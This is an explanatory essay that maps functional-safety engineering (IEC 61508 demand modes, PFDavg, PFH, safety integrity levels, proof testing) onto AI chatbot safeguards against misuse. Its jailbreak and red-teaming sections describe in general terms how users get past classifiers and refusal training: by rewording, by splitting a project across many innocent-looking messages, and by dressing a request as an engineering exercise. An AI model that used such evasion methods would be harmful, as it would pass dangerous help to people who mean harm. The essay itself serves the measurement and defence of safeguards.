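# Harmful Requests as Demands on a Safety Function: Probability of Failure on Demand for AI Safeguards

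## Safety functions, demands and chatbot safeguards

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, such as the trips, interlocks and shutdown valves that act when a machine or chemical plant goes wrong. Its basic international standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published between 1998 and 2000 and revised in 2010. The standard rates a protective function by the chance that it fails when needed or, for functions in frequent or constant use, by its rate of dangerous failures per hour. Companies that run AI chatbots also depend on protective functions. They train their models to refuse requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, screen user messages and model responses, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. A harmful request can count as a demand on these safeguards, and a jailbreak (an input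 that gets harmful help despite them) as a failure on demand.

No standard or paper appears to make that comparison in full. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) came close by arguing that developers should build guardrails (filters around a model) through a systematic process from specification to production release, as the standards for car and aircraft software require. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and contrasted them with functional safety, where engineers turn "acceptable" risk into a target probability of dangerous failure.

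### The vocabulary of a plant

A steel vessel in a chemical works receives gas through a feed pipe, and an ordinary controller holds the pressure near its working value. A separate pressure sensor, a small logic unit and a shut-off valve on the feed pipe provide a backup in case the controller fails. If the pressure passes a set limit, the valve shuts.

The vessel and its pipework are the *equipment under control*, a term that also covers machinery, transport and medical apparatus. *Harm* means physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here gas under pressure, and a *hazardous event* is an event that may result in harm, such as the vessel bursting. A *safety function* is a function "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for the equipment with respect to one specific hazardous event. Here the safety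 function is to shut the feed when the pressure passes the limit, and the sensor, logic unit and valve carry it out together. These definitions come from Part 4 of IEC 61508. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 with identical text, repeats them.

A *demand* is an event or condition that requires the safety function to act, so a demand on the valve occurs whenever the vessel's pressure crosses the limit. A *dangerous failure* stops the function from acting when it is needed. If the valve has rusted open, nobody may notice for months, because an idle valve looks much the same whether it works or not. Plants therefore run *proof tests* to reveal such faults before a demand does. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) defines the average probability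 of failure on demand as the probability that a device will be in a failed state when a demand occurs.

The valve can also shut while the pressure is normal. Engineers call this a *spurious trip*. It counts as a "safe failure" under IEC 61508, according to Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*. It still interrupts production, and restarting a plant has its own dangers.

How reliable a safety function must be depends on the risk. IEC 61508 expresses this requirement as a *safety integrity level* (SIL), one of four bands from SIL 1 (least strict) to SIL 4 (strictest). The level applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to valve, and each band's numerical limits depend on how often demands occur.

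The distinction between random hardware failures and systematic failures also matters for software. Rust and wear cause random hardware failures. A *systematic failure* follows deterministically from some cause, and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or the like removes it. If an engineer enters a pressure limit of 100 bar instead of 10, the safety function will fail on every demand between those two pressures, even if the valve is new.

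### How a request passes through the safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe the layers of AI safeguards in some detail in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer in their example is hypothetical, but they chose safeguards they expect leading AI companies to use.

Suppose a user asks the assistant how to make a nerve agent. An *input classifier*, a separate model that sorts requests into harmful and harmless, checks the message first. If it flags the message, the system rejects the request and logs the incident. Otherwise the message goes to the assistant. The developer has given the assistant *refusal training*, which teaches it to follow a written constitution that prohibits answers likely to aid large-scale harm, so it may decline. If it answers, an *output classifier* checks the request and the answer together. If it flags the pair as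 harmful, the system blocks the answer and logs the incident. The user receives the instructions only if all three layers fail on the same exchange.

*Account-level enforcement* works over a longer period. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer temporarily suspends an account that repeatedly sends suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In egregious cases, a human reviews the log and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks at sign-up make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets when an amateur could afford them, and retrains the assistant and the classifiers on known jailbreaks every 24 hours.

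These layers do different jobs. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes guardrails as controls that leave the model's weights unchanged (the weights are the numbers, learnt in training, that determine how a model behaves). The two classifiers fit that description, but refusal training works by changing the weights. A ban reduces the number of harmful requests that arrive later, so in engineers' terms it lowers the demand rate, the number of demands per unit of time. It does nothing about an answer already sent.

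### Jailbreaks and how people count them

*DecipherGuard* (2025) defines a jailbreak prompt as an unsafe prompt designed to bypass a model's guardrails or internal restrictions, and adds that it leads the model to output content it would normally avoid. This definition covers both purpose and effect, but a prompt can have one without the other. When the classifier blocks a cunning prompt, the safeguards have met that demand. A plainly worded request that gets past all the layers is a dangerous failure, even though it involves no cunning. Only the effect matters for a failure rate, so *jailbreak* here means an input that gets harmful help the safeguards are meant to withhold.

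A *universal jailbreak* is one reusable method that works for most harmful requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the method must turn any question into an input that gets the same response as unrestricted access would, and must be automatic or trivial for a person to carry out. The closest equivalent in a plant is a bypass switch left on, because anyone who has the method no longer faces a safeguard.

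A *red team* is a group of people whom the developer pays or otherwise rewards for showing that they can get past the safeguards without doing harm. The usual summary of a red team's test is the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attacks that the testers judge successful or, more often, the share of *goals*, the harmful things the attackers set out to obtain. Each goal may have taken many messages. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards), whereas most published tests record only success or failure. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks, or 79%, use pass–fail proportions as their main or sole measure. They recommend calling the result an "observed frequency" or "sample proportion" and keeping "probability" for something better calibrated.

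### The two vocabularies side by side

| In the plant | In the deployed chatbot | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment under control: the vessel and its pipework | The deployed model | Loose: the model also contains part of the protection |
| Hazardous event: the vessel bursts | Someone uses the model's help to injure people | Loose: the harm comes later and elsewhere, through a person's own acts |
| Demand: overpressure | Harmful request | Loose: the sender wants the function to fail |
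| Safety function: shut the feed at the limit | Withhold harmful help | Loose: no gauge measures harmfulness |
| Safe state: shutdown | Refusal or blocked answer | Close |
| Dangerous failure: the valve fails to close | Jailbreak | Loose: the wording of the demand helps to cause the failure |
| Spurious trip | False refusal, where a safeguard blocks a harmless request | Close |

The first loose row concerns separation. An engineer can remove the shut-off valve and test it in a workshop without changing the vessel. A chatbot's refusals can't be separated in this way, because refusal training adjusts the same network that produces harmful text. TR 5469 describes the general difficulty. In conventional safety software, engineers tie each identified risk to one or more mitigations and check each mitigation by itself. When the mitigation is a batch of training data, its effect on the finished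 model is uncertain, and data added later to address a second risk can weaken the protection against the first. Separate classifiers avoid some of these problems, although they are also trained.

The row on demands describes the most serious difference. Overpressure comes from causes such as a blocked outlet or a broken controller, which are unrelated to the valve's weak points. Someone whose request is refused can reword it, spread it over several innocent-looking messages or copy a trick from a forum, so the demands drift towards the inputs the safeguards handle worst. An engineer whose valve closed in 99 tests out of 100 can expect roughly that record to continue, but a developer whose safeguards stopped 99 attacks out of 100 has much less reason to expect the same, because the next attacker may start from the attack that worked.

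Chatbot safeguards also lack an equivalent of the pressure gauge. Pressure is a single quantity that can be compared with a limit specified in the design. Whether a question about toxins is harmful depends on what the answer would make possible and sometimes on who is asking, and a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same words. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* attributes much of the difficulty of building guardrails to this problem of establishing what they should be required to do.

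Jailbreaks also differ from a stuck valve in when the fault appears. The rusted valve has failed before the pressure rises and would fail on any demand, whereas a safeguard may stop one wording and miss another a minute later, when only the input has changed. That looks more like a systematic failure, which remains until the developer retrains or redesigns something, though the same input may not work every time because models generate text with some randomness. This matters for estimating a probability of failure. The draft third edition of the standard's first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A manufacturer may still claim the target figure for a safety function by meeting all the standard's requirements, but a chatbot developer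 has no equivalent list.

### What the standards cover

Standards bodies have started to write about AI, but mostly in machinery. TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety-related function, non-AI safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. It gives guidance but imposes no requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out. It sorts AI components into three classes: existing standards suffice for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no known methods reduced risk sufficiently when the report was published. TR 5469 suggests that deep learning models are likely to belong to Class II or III.

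A chatbot's classifiers come closest to the first use, AI inside a safety function, although they don't protect an industrial plant. The report is less helpful on misuse. It notes that risk assessment under IEC 61508 extends to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a phrase that fits an operator who overloads a press better than a user who means to hurt strangers. Its clause on malicious inputs covers cases such as stickers that make an image recogniser misread an object, but a note there limits the document to maintaining functional safety under an AI-specific security threat and excludes control of the malevolent action itself. The clause's idea of analysing who the attackers and victims might be does apply to chatbots. Protection may be unnecessary where the only possible victims are the attackers themselves, which is not the case with weapons advice.

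A joint working group of the international committees for AI and for functional safety is developing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope of the third part covers the same three uses and adds general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. It does not include the misuse of general-purpose models. The third part was still a committee draft in spring 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which gives 11 April as the closing date for comments.

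The February 2025 draft of the new edition of IEC 61508 applies the standard to Class I AI software, and to Class II AI software in combination with TS 22440. For Class III, it provides only that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware running the software. Large language models probably belong in Class III, though no source here settles it. If they do, a developer could not claim a SIL for refusal training under this edition. The draft requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in hazard analysis, but excludes the precautions needed to stop unauthorised persons from impairing a safety system. That exclusion nearly describes jailbreakers, but most of them are authorised users of the service. The later scope text, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), keeps the limit on malevolent action and has no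 provision for general-purpose models. The final vote on the new edition closes on 13 November 2026, so the 2010 edition stands until then.

### Two quantities

Anyone applying the engineers' method to a chatbot therefore has to supply the numbers without help from a standard. In the vessel example, if the pressure passes the limit once in ten years and the valve fails on one demand in a hundred, an overpressure goes unchecked about once in a thousand years. An invented example for a chatbot has safeguards that fail on one harmful request in a thousand. If it receives ten harmful requests a day, it gives harmful help about once in a hundred days, but the same safeguards fail about ten times a day if it receives ten thousand.

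For AI tests, Yu and colleagues similarly propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real traffic that such requests make up. Both calculations need the probability that the safeguard fails and a measure of how often it is needed. The first is hard to give as a single number because it depends on who is attacking and how many times they try. The second is hard to measure because harmful requests arrive among far more harmless ones and may look just like them.

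## Low-demand, high-demand and continuous operation

IEC 61508 measures a safety function by its average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) or its average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH), depending on how often demands occur. The choice seems to matter for a chatbot because the rate of harmful requests is hard to measure, and engineers can calculate a valve's PFH without knowing the demand rate.

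### The three modes

Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the definitions from the 2010 edition. A function in *low-demand mode* acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year. A function in *high-demand mode* differs only in that demands come more than once a year. The vessel's shut-off valve, with one demand in ten years, operates in low-demand mode. A function in *continuous mode* keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* lists burner control in furnaces and fly-by-wire control of aircraft among its examples. If a continuous-mode function fails, an accident can follow without any further event.

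The mode of a safety function depends on how often a hazard requires it to act, so equipment that runs all the time isn't necessarily in continuous mode. Intertek gives the example of a household smoke alarm, which senses the air constantly but is a low-demand function because it may never have to respond to a fire.

The safety functions within an industry tend to operate in the same mode. According to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, process plants mostly have low-demand functions, because a separate control system deals with ordinary disturbances. Machinery has high-demand or continuous functions, and railway signalling is continuous. But King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* found that between 1% and 10% of the safety functions in each of five groups of process-industry studies were in high-demand mode.

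Some sources define low demand differently because the wording changed between editions. Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation And High* reproduces IEC guidance from 2005, in which demands must come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as proof tests. A function that exceeds either limit falls into a single category, "high demand or continuous". The 2010 edition dropped the condition about proof tests, but the IEC data dictionary entry *mode of operation (SIL)* still has it. A valve that meets one demand a year and undergoes a proof test every five years is low-demand under the 2010 wording but high-demand under the older wording, since one demand a year is more than twice 0.2 tests a year. IEC's draft of the third edition keeps three separate modes, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication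 date.

### The two tables of safety integrity levels

Each SIL has one range for low-demand functions and another for the other two modes.

| SIL | Low demand: PFDavg | High demand and continuous: PFH, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ |

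A low-demand function at SIL 2 fails on fewer than one demand in a hundred. A high-demand function at SIL 1 fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. PFH originally stood for "probability of dangerous failure per hour", a name IEC abandoned because the quantity is a frequency.

Both columns stop at SIL 4. In Part 5 of the draft third edition, IEC sets the lowest target for a single safety-related system at a PFDavg of 10⁻⁵ or a PFH of 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to a note, these limits are what relatively complex systems can currently achieve, although simpler designs may do better.

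### How engineers calculate PFDavg

Suppose a protective function has a single channel, meaning one sensor, one logic unit and one valve. Let λ be its rate of *dangerous undetected failures*, those that no alarm or self-check reveals, and let T be the interval between proof tests.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive PFDavg from a few assumptions. The failure rate is constant, each proof test returns the channel to a condition "as good as new", and other kinds of downtime are small enough to ignore. The probability that the channel has failed by time t after a test is then

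F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

which is very nearly λt when λt is small. To get the average over the interval, integrate and divide by its length:

PFDavg ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

The probability of being in a failed state rises almost linearly from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so its average is about λT/2.

Suppose λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour and the plant tests the channel once a year, so T is 8,760 hours. Then PFDavg is approximately λT/2, or 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 range, though claiming SIL 2 also means meeting the standard's other requirements. PFDavg is also the average share of time the channel is not working, here about 38 hours a year. Lundteigen and Rausand remark that "on demand" is slightly misleading because λT/2 doesn't contain the demand rate.

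The probability of failure can vary a good deal around its average. If the plant tested this channel every two years, PFDavg would be about 0.0088, still within SIL 2, but the probability that the channel had failed would exceed the SIL 2 limit of 0.01 more than 40% of the time. IEC's draft Part 5 suggests that when test intervals are long, a plant might also limit the probability just before a test, or require it to stay below the limit for, say, 90% of the time.

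In low-demand mode, engineers multiply PFDavg by the demand rate to get the frequency of hazardous events. With yearly tests and one demand in ten years, the example gives 0.1 × 0.0044, or about 0.00044 hazardous events a year, which is roughly one every 2,300 years. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is*, also based on IEC guidance, adds the condition that the causes of demands must be adequately independent of the causes of failure, so the fault that raises the pressure must not also disable the valve.

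### Why hazardous events cannot outnumber failures

This multiplication stops working when demands are frequent. King, a reliability specialist at ABB Consulting, gives the example of a function that fails dangerously once in 25 years and has a proof test every year. Its PFDavg is 0.02. With one demand in ten years, the multiplication gives one hazardous event in 500 years, which is reasonable. With 100 demands a year, it gives two hazardous events a year, although the function fails only once in 25 years.

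The vessel can burst only if overpressure occurs while the valve isn't working. A burst is obvious and stops the process, and the plant repairs or replaces the valve before restarting, so each valve failure leads to at most one burst. More frequent demands make overpressure more likely to occur between a valve failure and the next proof test, but they don't make the valve fail more often. The rate of hazardous events therefore can't exceed the valve's failure rate, λ.

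For a single channel, King uses a formula that covers both ends of the range. With demand rate D, the frequency of hazardous events is

H = λ(1 − e^(−DT/2)).

A failure at a random moment occurs, on average, half an interval before the next proof test, and about DT/2 demands arrive in that time. If demands arrive at random, the expression in brackets is the chance that at least one arrives before the test. This is an approximation because it uses the average wait for every failure. When D is small, the formula reduces to D × λT/2, the low-demand multiplication, and when D is large, it approaches λ. For the channel with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 0.00876 per year, and a yearly test, the two calculations compare as follows.

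| Demands a year | Hazardous events a year, by D × PFDavg | Hazardous events a year, by King's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00043 |
| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0034 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.0087 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.0088 |

Because of this ceiling, PFH can be calculated without a demand rate. Rausand and Lundteigen show in *Calculation of PFH* that PFH for a single channel is very nearly λ, assuming at most one failure occurs between tests. An engineer therefore only needs to keep λ below the tolerable frequency of hazardous events, whether demands come monthly or every minute.

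The choice of calculation also affects what a plant buys. King describes a drum in an oil and gas facility whose pressure protection would face about 22 demands a year. The target was one explosion in a million years, and other protections and circumstances reduced the risk by a factor of 50,000 after a failure. The pressure protection could therefore fail once in 20 years, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is SIL 1. The low-demand calculation would have required a PFDavg of 0.0023, which is SIL 2, so the plant would have paid for better protection than it needed.

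### Where the two tables meet

Each PFH limit in the table is the matching PFDavg limit multiplied by 10⁻⁴ per hour. For example, the upper limit for SIL 2 is 10⁻² for PFDavg and 10⁻⁶ per hour for PFH. A function that fails on one demand in a hundred and meets one demand every 10,000 hours lets through 10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ hazardous events an hour, so the two limits agree at that demand rate. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* points out that 10,000 hours is roughly a year, the interval the standard uses to divide low demand from high.

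The same channel can get different levels from the two columns. The example channel's PFDavg of 0.0044 is in the SIL 2 range, but its PFH of 10⁻⁶ per hour is at the bottom of the SIL 1 range. Its two calculated hazard rates, D × λT/2 and λ, are equal only when D is 2/T, or two demands for every proof test. The older definition of low demand used this rate as a limit, which kept D × λT/2 from exceeding λ. The once-a-year limit alone doesn't guarantee this when proof tests are several years apart.

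Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the distinction between low and high demand "somewhat arbitrary". He derives an approximation for PFDavg that includes the demand rate, assuming that each demand also tests the function. He argues that engineers should use this PFDavg, or the resulting hazard rate, for both low and high demand, and regards PFH as most relevant to continuous mode. Lundteigen and Rausand also ask why the border is at once a year, and note that the low-demand measure can serve for part of the high-demand range. The simple formulas become less accurate gradually as demands become more frequent. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, found that the standard PFD formulas for a two-channel system remained usable but grew "exceedingly conservative",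 meaning that they overstated the danger.

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, show how much depends on the choice of measure, though they don't object to the border itself. The process industry's version of the standard allows either PFD or PFH for a high-demand function but gives no guidance on choosing between them. Their case study is a pressure-relief function with a mechanical backup. As demands rise from 2 to 20 a year, the required PFH stays the same, but the required PFD tightens from 0.005 to 0.0005, which moves the function from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The necessary proof-test interval falls from 2,439 hours to 244, or about 36 tests a year. They consider testing that often unrealistic, partly because the tests would wear out the equipment, and suggest that plants take credit for demands the function has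 met successfully.

### A chatbot has several modes

A mode of operation applies to a safety function and its hazard, so a chatbot as a whole doesn't have one. Intertek similarly notes that the same industrial device may serve in both low-demand and high-demand applications. An output classifier that blocks help with fraud and help with nerve agents performs two safety functions. In an invented example, it might face 2,000 requests for fraudulent emails an hour and one serious attempt to get help with a nerve agent every two years. By the once-a-year rule, the fraud function would be high-demand and the nerve-agent function low-demand. Real figures would depend on what counts as one demand and on whether a developer can identify the serious attempts in its traffic.

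The classifier reads every message, but that alone does not make either function continuous. A smoke alarm's sensor is also always on, though it rarely detects smoke. IEC's 2005 guidance treated continuous operation as very high demand, and 2,000 fraud requests an hour might qualify. That would not change the table, though, because high-demand and continuous modes both use PFH.

Under the standard's rule, PFH is the measure to use for the fraud function. The valve's PFH can leave out demands only because of the way valves fail. If the fraud function's PFH also needed no demand rate, the developer could rate the function without separating harmful requests from harmless ones in its logs.

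### Failures that depend on the input

The valve is either working or failed. It fails at some moment, usually through wear or corrosion, and stays failed until someone repairs it. While it works, a thousand demands do no more harm than one. The failure rate λ measures how often a working valve fails per unit of time, whether or not demands arrive.

A chatbot's safeguards, like ordinary software, work on some inputs and fail on others from the day they are released. Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, observes that software does not wear out and that all its faults are systematic. His example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to convert a number into a format too small to hold it. The active computer and its identical backup both shut down, and the rocket broke up about 39 seconds after the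 flight sequence began. The fault was in the software before launch, and a value reached during the flight exposed it.

When failure depends on the input, the number of failures grows with the number of demands. If D harmful requests arrive each hour and the safeguards fail on each with probability p, the expected number of failures an hour is D × p. With 1,000 harmful requests an hour and a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ (again invented figures), the safeguards would give harmful help 0.1 times an hour on average, or about 876 times a year. For high-demand functions, the limit for SIL 1, the least strict level, is 10⁻⁵ an hour, so this rate is 10,000 times too high. On the low-demand table, the same 10⁻⁴ would fall within SIL 3.

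Doubling the traffic would double the failures, with no λ at which they level off. The only limit is D, reached when every harmful request succeeds. To get below 10⁻⁵ failures an hour at this demand rate, the safeguards would need a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per request, a thousandth of the lowest PFDavg IEC allows as a target for a single system in low-demand mode. The developer must therefore still measure demand if the service is called high-demand, because calculating its failures per hour requires the demand rate.

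Nobody has set SIL 1's limit of 10⁻⁵ failures an hour as a target for chatbots, and one fraudulent email does much less harm than a burst vessel. In a plant, the required level depends on the tolerable risk and on whatever may prevent injury after the protective function has failed, as with the factor of 50,000 in King's case. A developer could likewise argue that most harmful answers lead to no injury, and set a less strict limit for fraud than for nerve agents. Such a limit might make 0.1 failures an hour acceptable, but the developer would still need D to know that the rate was 0.1.

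Chatbot safeguards can also fail suddenly and stay failed. Suppose a faulty software update disconnects the classifier about once a year, and the developer checks the connection every hour. By the valve's formula, λT/2, the classifier is disconnected about 0.000057 of the time. The average outage lasts half an hour, so at 1,000 harmful requests an hour, about 500 a year arrive unscreened, though the model may still refuse many of them.

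The ceiling doesn't apply here either, even though the disconnected classifier behaves much like a dead valve. A burst vessel halts the process and reveals the failure, but a chatbot keeps serving other users after giving a harmful answer, and the developer may not know about it. The multiplication that misled engineers in King's example therefore gives the right count here, about 500 (1,000 requests an hour × 8,760 hours × 0.000057).

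### Red-teaming as a proof test

A plant keeps PFDavg low by testing often, since halving the test interval T halves λT/2. Red-teaming looks like the counterpart of a proof test for AI safeguards, but whether it can also keep PFDavg low depends on the kind of failure.

A true proof test can easily detect a disconnected classifier without a red team. The developer sends a request that the classifier is known to block and checks that it is blocked. This is similar to pressing the test button on a smoke alarm, which Intertek recommends doing every month to make sure the alarm sounds, though a successful press doesn't show that the alarm would detect every kind of fire. An automatic check of the classifier could easily run every minute, without the wear that limits testing in a plant.

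The analogy is harder to apply to jailbreaks, and it works best for universal ones. From the time an outsider discovers a universal jailbreak until the developer fixes it, the safeguard has something close to a hidden failure that began at a particular moment. Suppose outsiders find a new universal jailbreak every 200 days on average, and the developer red-teams every seven days. If each round found every such jailbreak and the developer fixed it at once, λT/2 would be 7/400, so a universal jailbreak unknown to the developer would be open a little under 2% of the time.

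This result depends heavily on the red team finding everything. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, an appendix from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, covers the same difficulty in plants, where some tests reveal only some faults. If the red team in the example can find only half the universal jailbreaks, and the rest stay open until the developer replaces the whole system after 180 days, at least one is open about 20% of the time. Holding rounds every day instead of every week would hardly help, because nearly all the exposure comes from jailbreaks the red team misses. A developer also has no obvious way to learn what share the red team misses, whereas an engineer can list the ways a valve fails and see which ones a test covers.

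The assumption that a test leaves the equipment "as good as new" fails as well. When a valve closes fully in its proof test, the engineer takes the probability that it has failed to be zero and assumes that it rises again from there. A red-team round that finds nothing is evidence that p is low, but it doesn't lower p, because the safeguards miss the same inputs before and after the round. If the round finds a jailbreak, retraining can block it but may weaken protection elsewhere.

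A developer can give ordinary demands little weight as tests of an AI safeguard, although Hokstad's calculation counts them as tests and Lundteigen and colleagues propose doing so for plants. When a valve closes in response to rising pressure, operators learn that it can do what the next demand will require, whereas a developer whose classifier blocks a request learns only that it blocks that wording. Failed demands are also less informative than in a plant, because a successful jailbreaker has little reason to report one unless the developer pays for reports.

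Repair takes time even after a test has found the fault. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate that if demands come once a week and a repair takes 24 hours, the chance of a demand arriving during the repair is about 14%. At 1,000 harmful requests an hour, a chatbot would receive 24,000 during a repair of the same length, and anyone who knows the jailbreak could use it. A plant can shut down the equipment until the repair is complete, in which case Lundteigen and Rausand don't count the repair time towards PFDavg. Similarly, the chatbot's operator could withdraw the model, or block a whole subject such as toxicology and refuse many harmless requests in the meantime.

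## What counts as one demand

To work out how often safeguards fail, a developer has to count the demands on them. In a process plant this is usually easy. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, doesn't formally define a demand, but Lundteigen and colleagues read the term as a predefined process state or event that requires the safety function to respond. In their pressure-relief case, a demand occurs when the pressure reaches the set point at which the valve should open.

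A chatbot developer has no set point, and must decide both which requests are harmful and how many of them make up one demand. Suppose one actor sends a chatbot 1,000 messages to get ten separate pieces of help with a harmful project. The safeguards let through 4 harmful answers, which give the actor 3 of those pieces, one of them split across two answers. The failure probability is 0.4% if each message counts as a demand, 30% if each piece of help does, and 100% if the whole project does.

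### Text, intent and effect

A developer could judge a request by its text, by what the user intends, or by what an answer would make possible.

The text of a request is the easiest basis for counting demands because the classifier always has it, but a small change of wording can change the verdict. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave o3, an OpenAI model, two prompts that asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. A developer who counts only the blunter prompt as a demand would record one demand and no failures, even though the model gave out the details.

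Intent is closer to the ordinary idea of misuse, but a developer can't observe it. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution for its Claude models that Claude usually can't verify what users say about themselves. It imagines 1,000 people sending the same question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when combined. Most are curious or want to avoid an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that five mean harm. Counting by intent then gives five demands among 1,000 identical messages. A safeguard that has only the text can either answer everyone and fail on all five demands, or refuse everyone, including the 995 who mean no harm. Anthropic therefore treats each response as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send that message. It thinks this question is probably fine to answer, because the information is easy to find and useful for safety. For some tasks, though, it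 wants Claude to refuse even if only one sender in a million could use the help to harm others.

Users sometimes state their intent. Anthropic wants Claude to explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who adds that the knife is for killing his sister. Researchers who label intent also rely mostly on what the text says. Yuan and colleagues used only the wording of their prompts to sort them into benign, dual-use (legitimate-looking but open to harmful use) and malicious, and they acknowledge that the labels can be subjective.

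OpenAI has moved its rules towards the third criterion, effect. According to Yuan and colleagues, its earlier policy on wrongdoing depended on whether the prompt sought advice or instructions, and the newer one depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. A question about how car thieves work can therefore get a broad overview without operational detail. Intent still matters when a user makes it clear. If someone announces a plan to blow up a building, the policy calls for refusing even general information that it otherwise allows.

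Defining demands by effect is also the closest match to a plant, where the pressure limit depends on what the pressure will do to the vessel, whatever made it rise. A request should count as a demand if the model would have given a harmful answer without its safeguards, which is the baseline Clymer and colleagues use when they grade answers. If only requests that actually received harmful answers counted, every demand would be a failure and the PFD would always be 100%. Under this definition, the number of demands depends on the model. A question that a weak model can't answer is not a demand on its safeguards, but it becomes one when the developer installs a more capable model, even if the traffic stays the same.

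In the example, all 1,000 messages are demands by intent, even the greetings and background questions, because they all serve the harmful project. If only 200 of them would have gotten harmful help from an unprotected model, the failure probability by effect is 4 in 200, or 2%, which moves the same safeguards from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1.

### Message, conversation, goal and campaign

The next table keeps all 1,000 messages and changes only the unit counted as one demand. It assumes that the actor spread the messages over 20 conversations and got each harmful answer in a different one. The bands are defined for low-demand functions, so they are included only for comparison.

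| Unit | Demands | Failures | Failure probability | Low-demand band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% | SIL 2 |
| Conversation | 20 | 4 | 20% | None |
| Goal | 10 | 3 | 30% | None |
| Campaign | 1 | 1 | 100% | None |

SIL 1, the lowest level, requires a failure probability below 10%. Depending on what counts as one demand, the same month of events either meets the numerical limit for SIL 2 or fails to meet even the limit for SIL 1.

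The conversation is an awkward unit because the user decides when to start a new one. If the actor had used 200 chats instead of 20, the failure probability would have been 2%, with no change in the harm or the safeguards. A goal stays the same when the actor rewords a request or starts again, but the developer has to infer it from the messages. A campaign, meaning all of one actor's attempts at one harmful project, is even harder to identify because it may run for weeks and use several accounts.

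The developer must also decide what counts as a failure within each unit. The 100% for the campaign assumes that meeting any one goal is enough. If the actor were building a weapon that required all ten pieces of help, getting three would not be enough, and the failure probability per campaign would be zero. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) counts a campaign as caught if the monitor denies any of its harmful requests. By that rule, the safeguards in the example caught the campaign as soon as they refused one message, although the actor went on to meet three goals, so subtracting the paper's catch rate from 100% does not give a PFD. The rule makes sense in a study of detection, where a single alert might start an investigation, and the paper also measures how far an attack gets before the first denial.

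### Matching the units

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD, as engineers do for a plant, gives a sensible result only if both count demands in the same unit. In the example, the calculation is right for all three units: 1,000 messages × 0.004 gives 4 harmful answers, 10 goals × 0.3 gives 3 goals met, and 1 campaign × 1 gives 1 successful campaign.

The estimate will be wrong if the number of demands and the failure probability use different units. Multiplying ten goals by the failure probability per message gives 0.04 goals met, when the correct figure is 3. Multiplying 1,000 messages by the failure probability per goal gives 300 goals met, when the actor had only ten. A developer could easily make this mistake by taking the number of harmful messages from its logs and the failure probability from a red-team test that scores goals.

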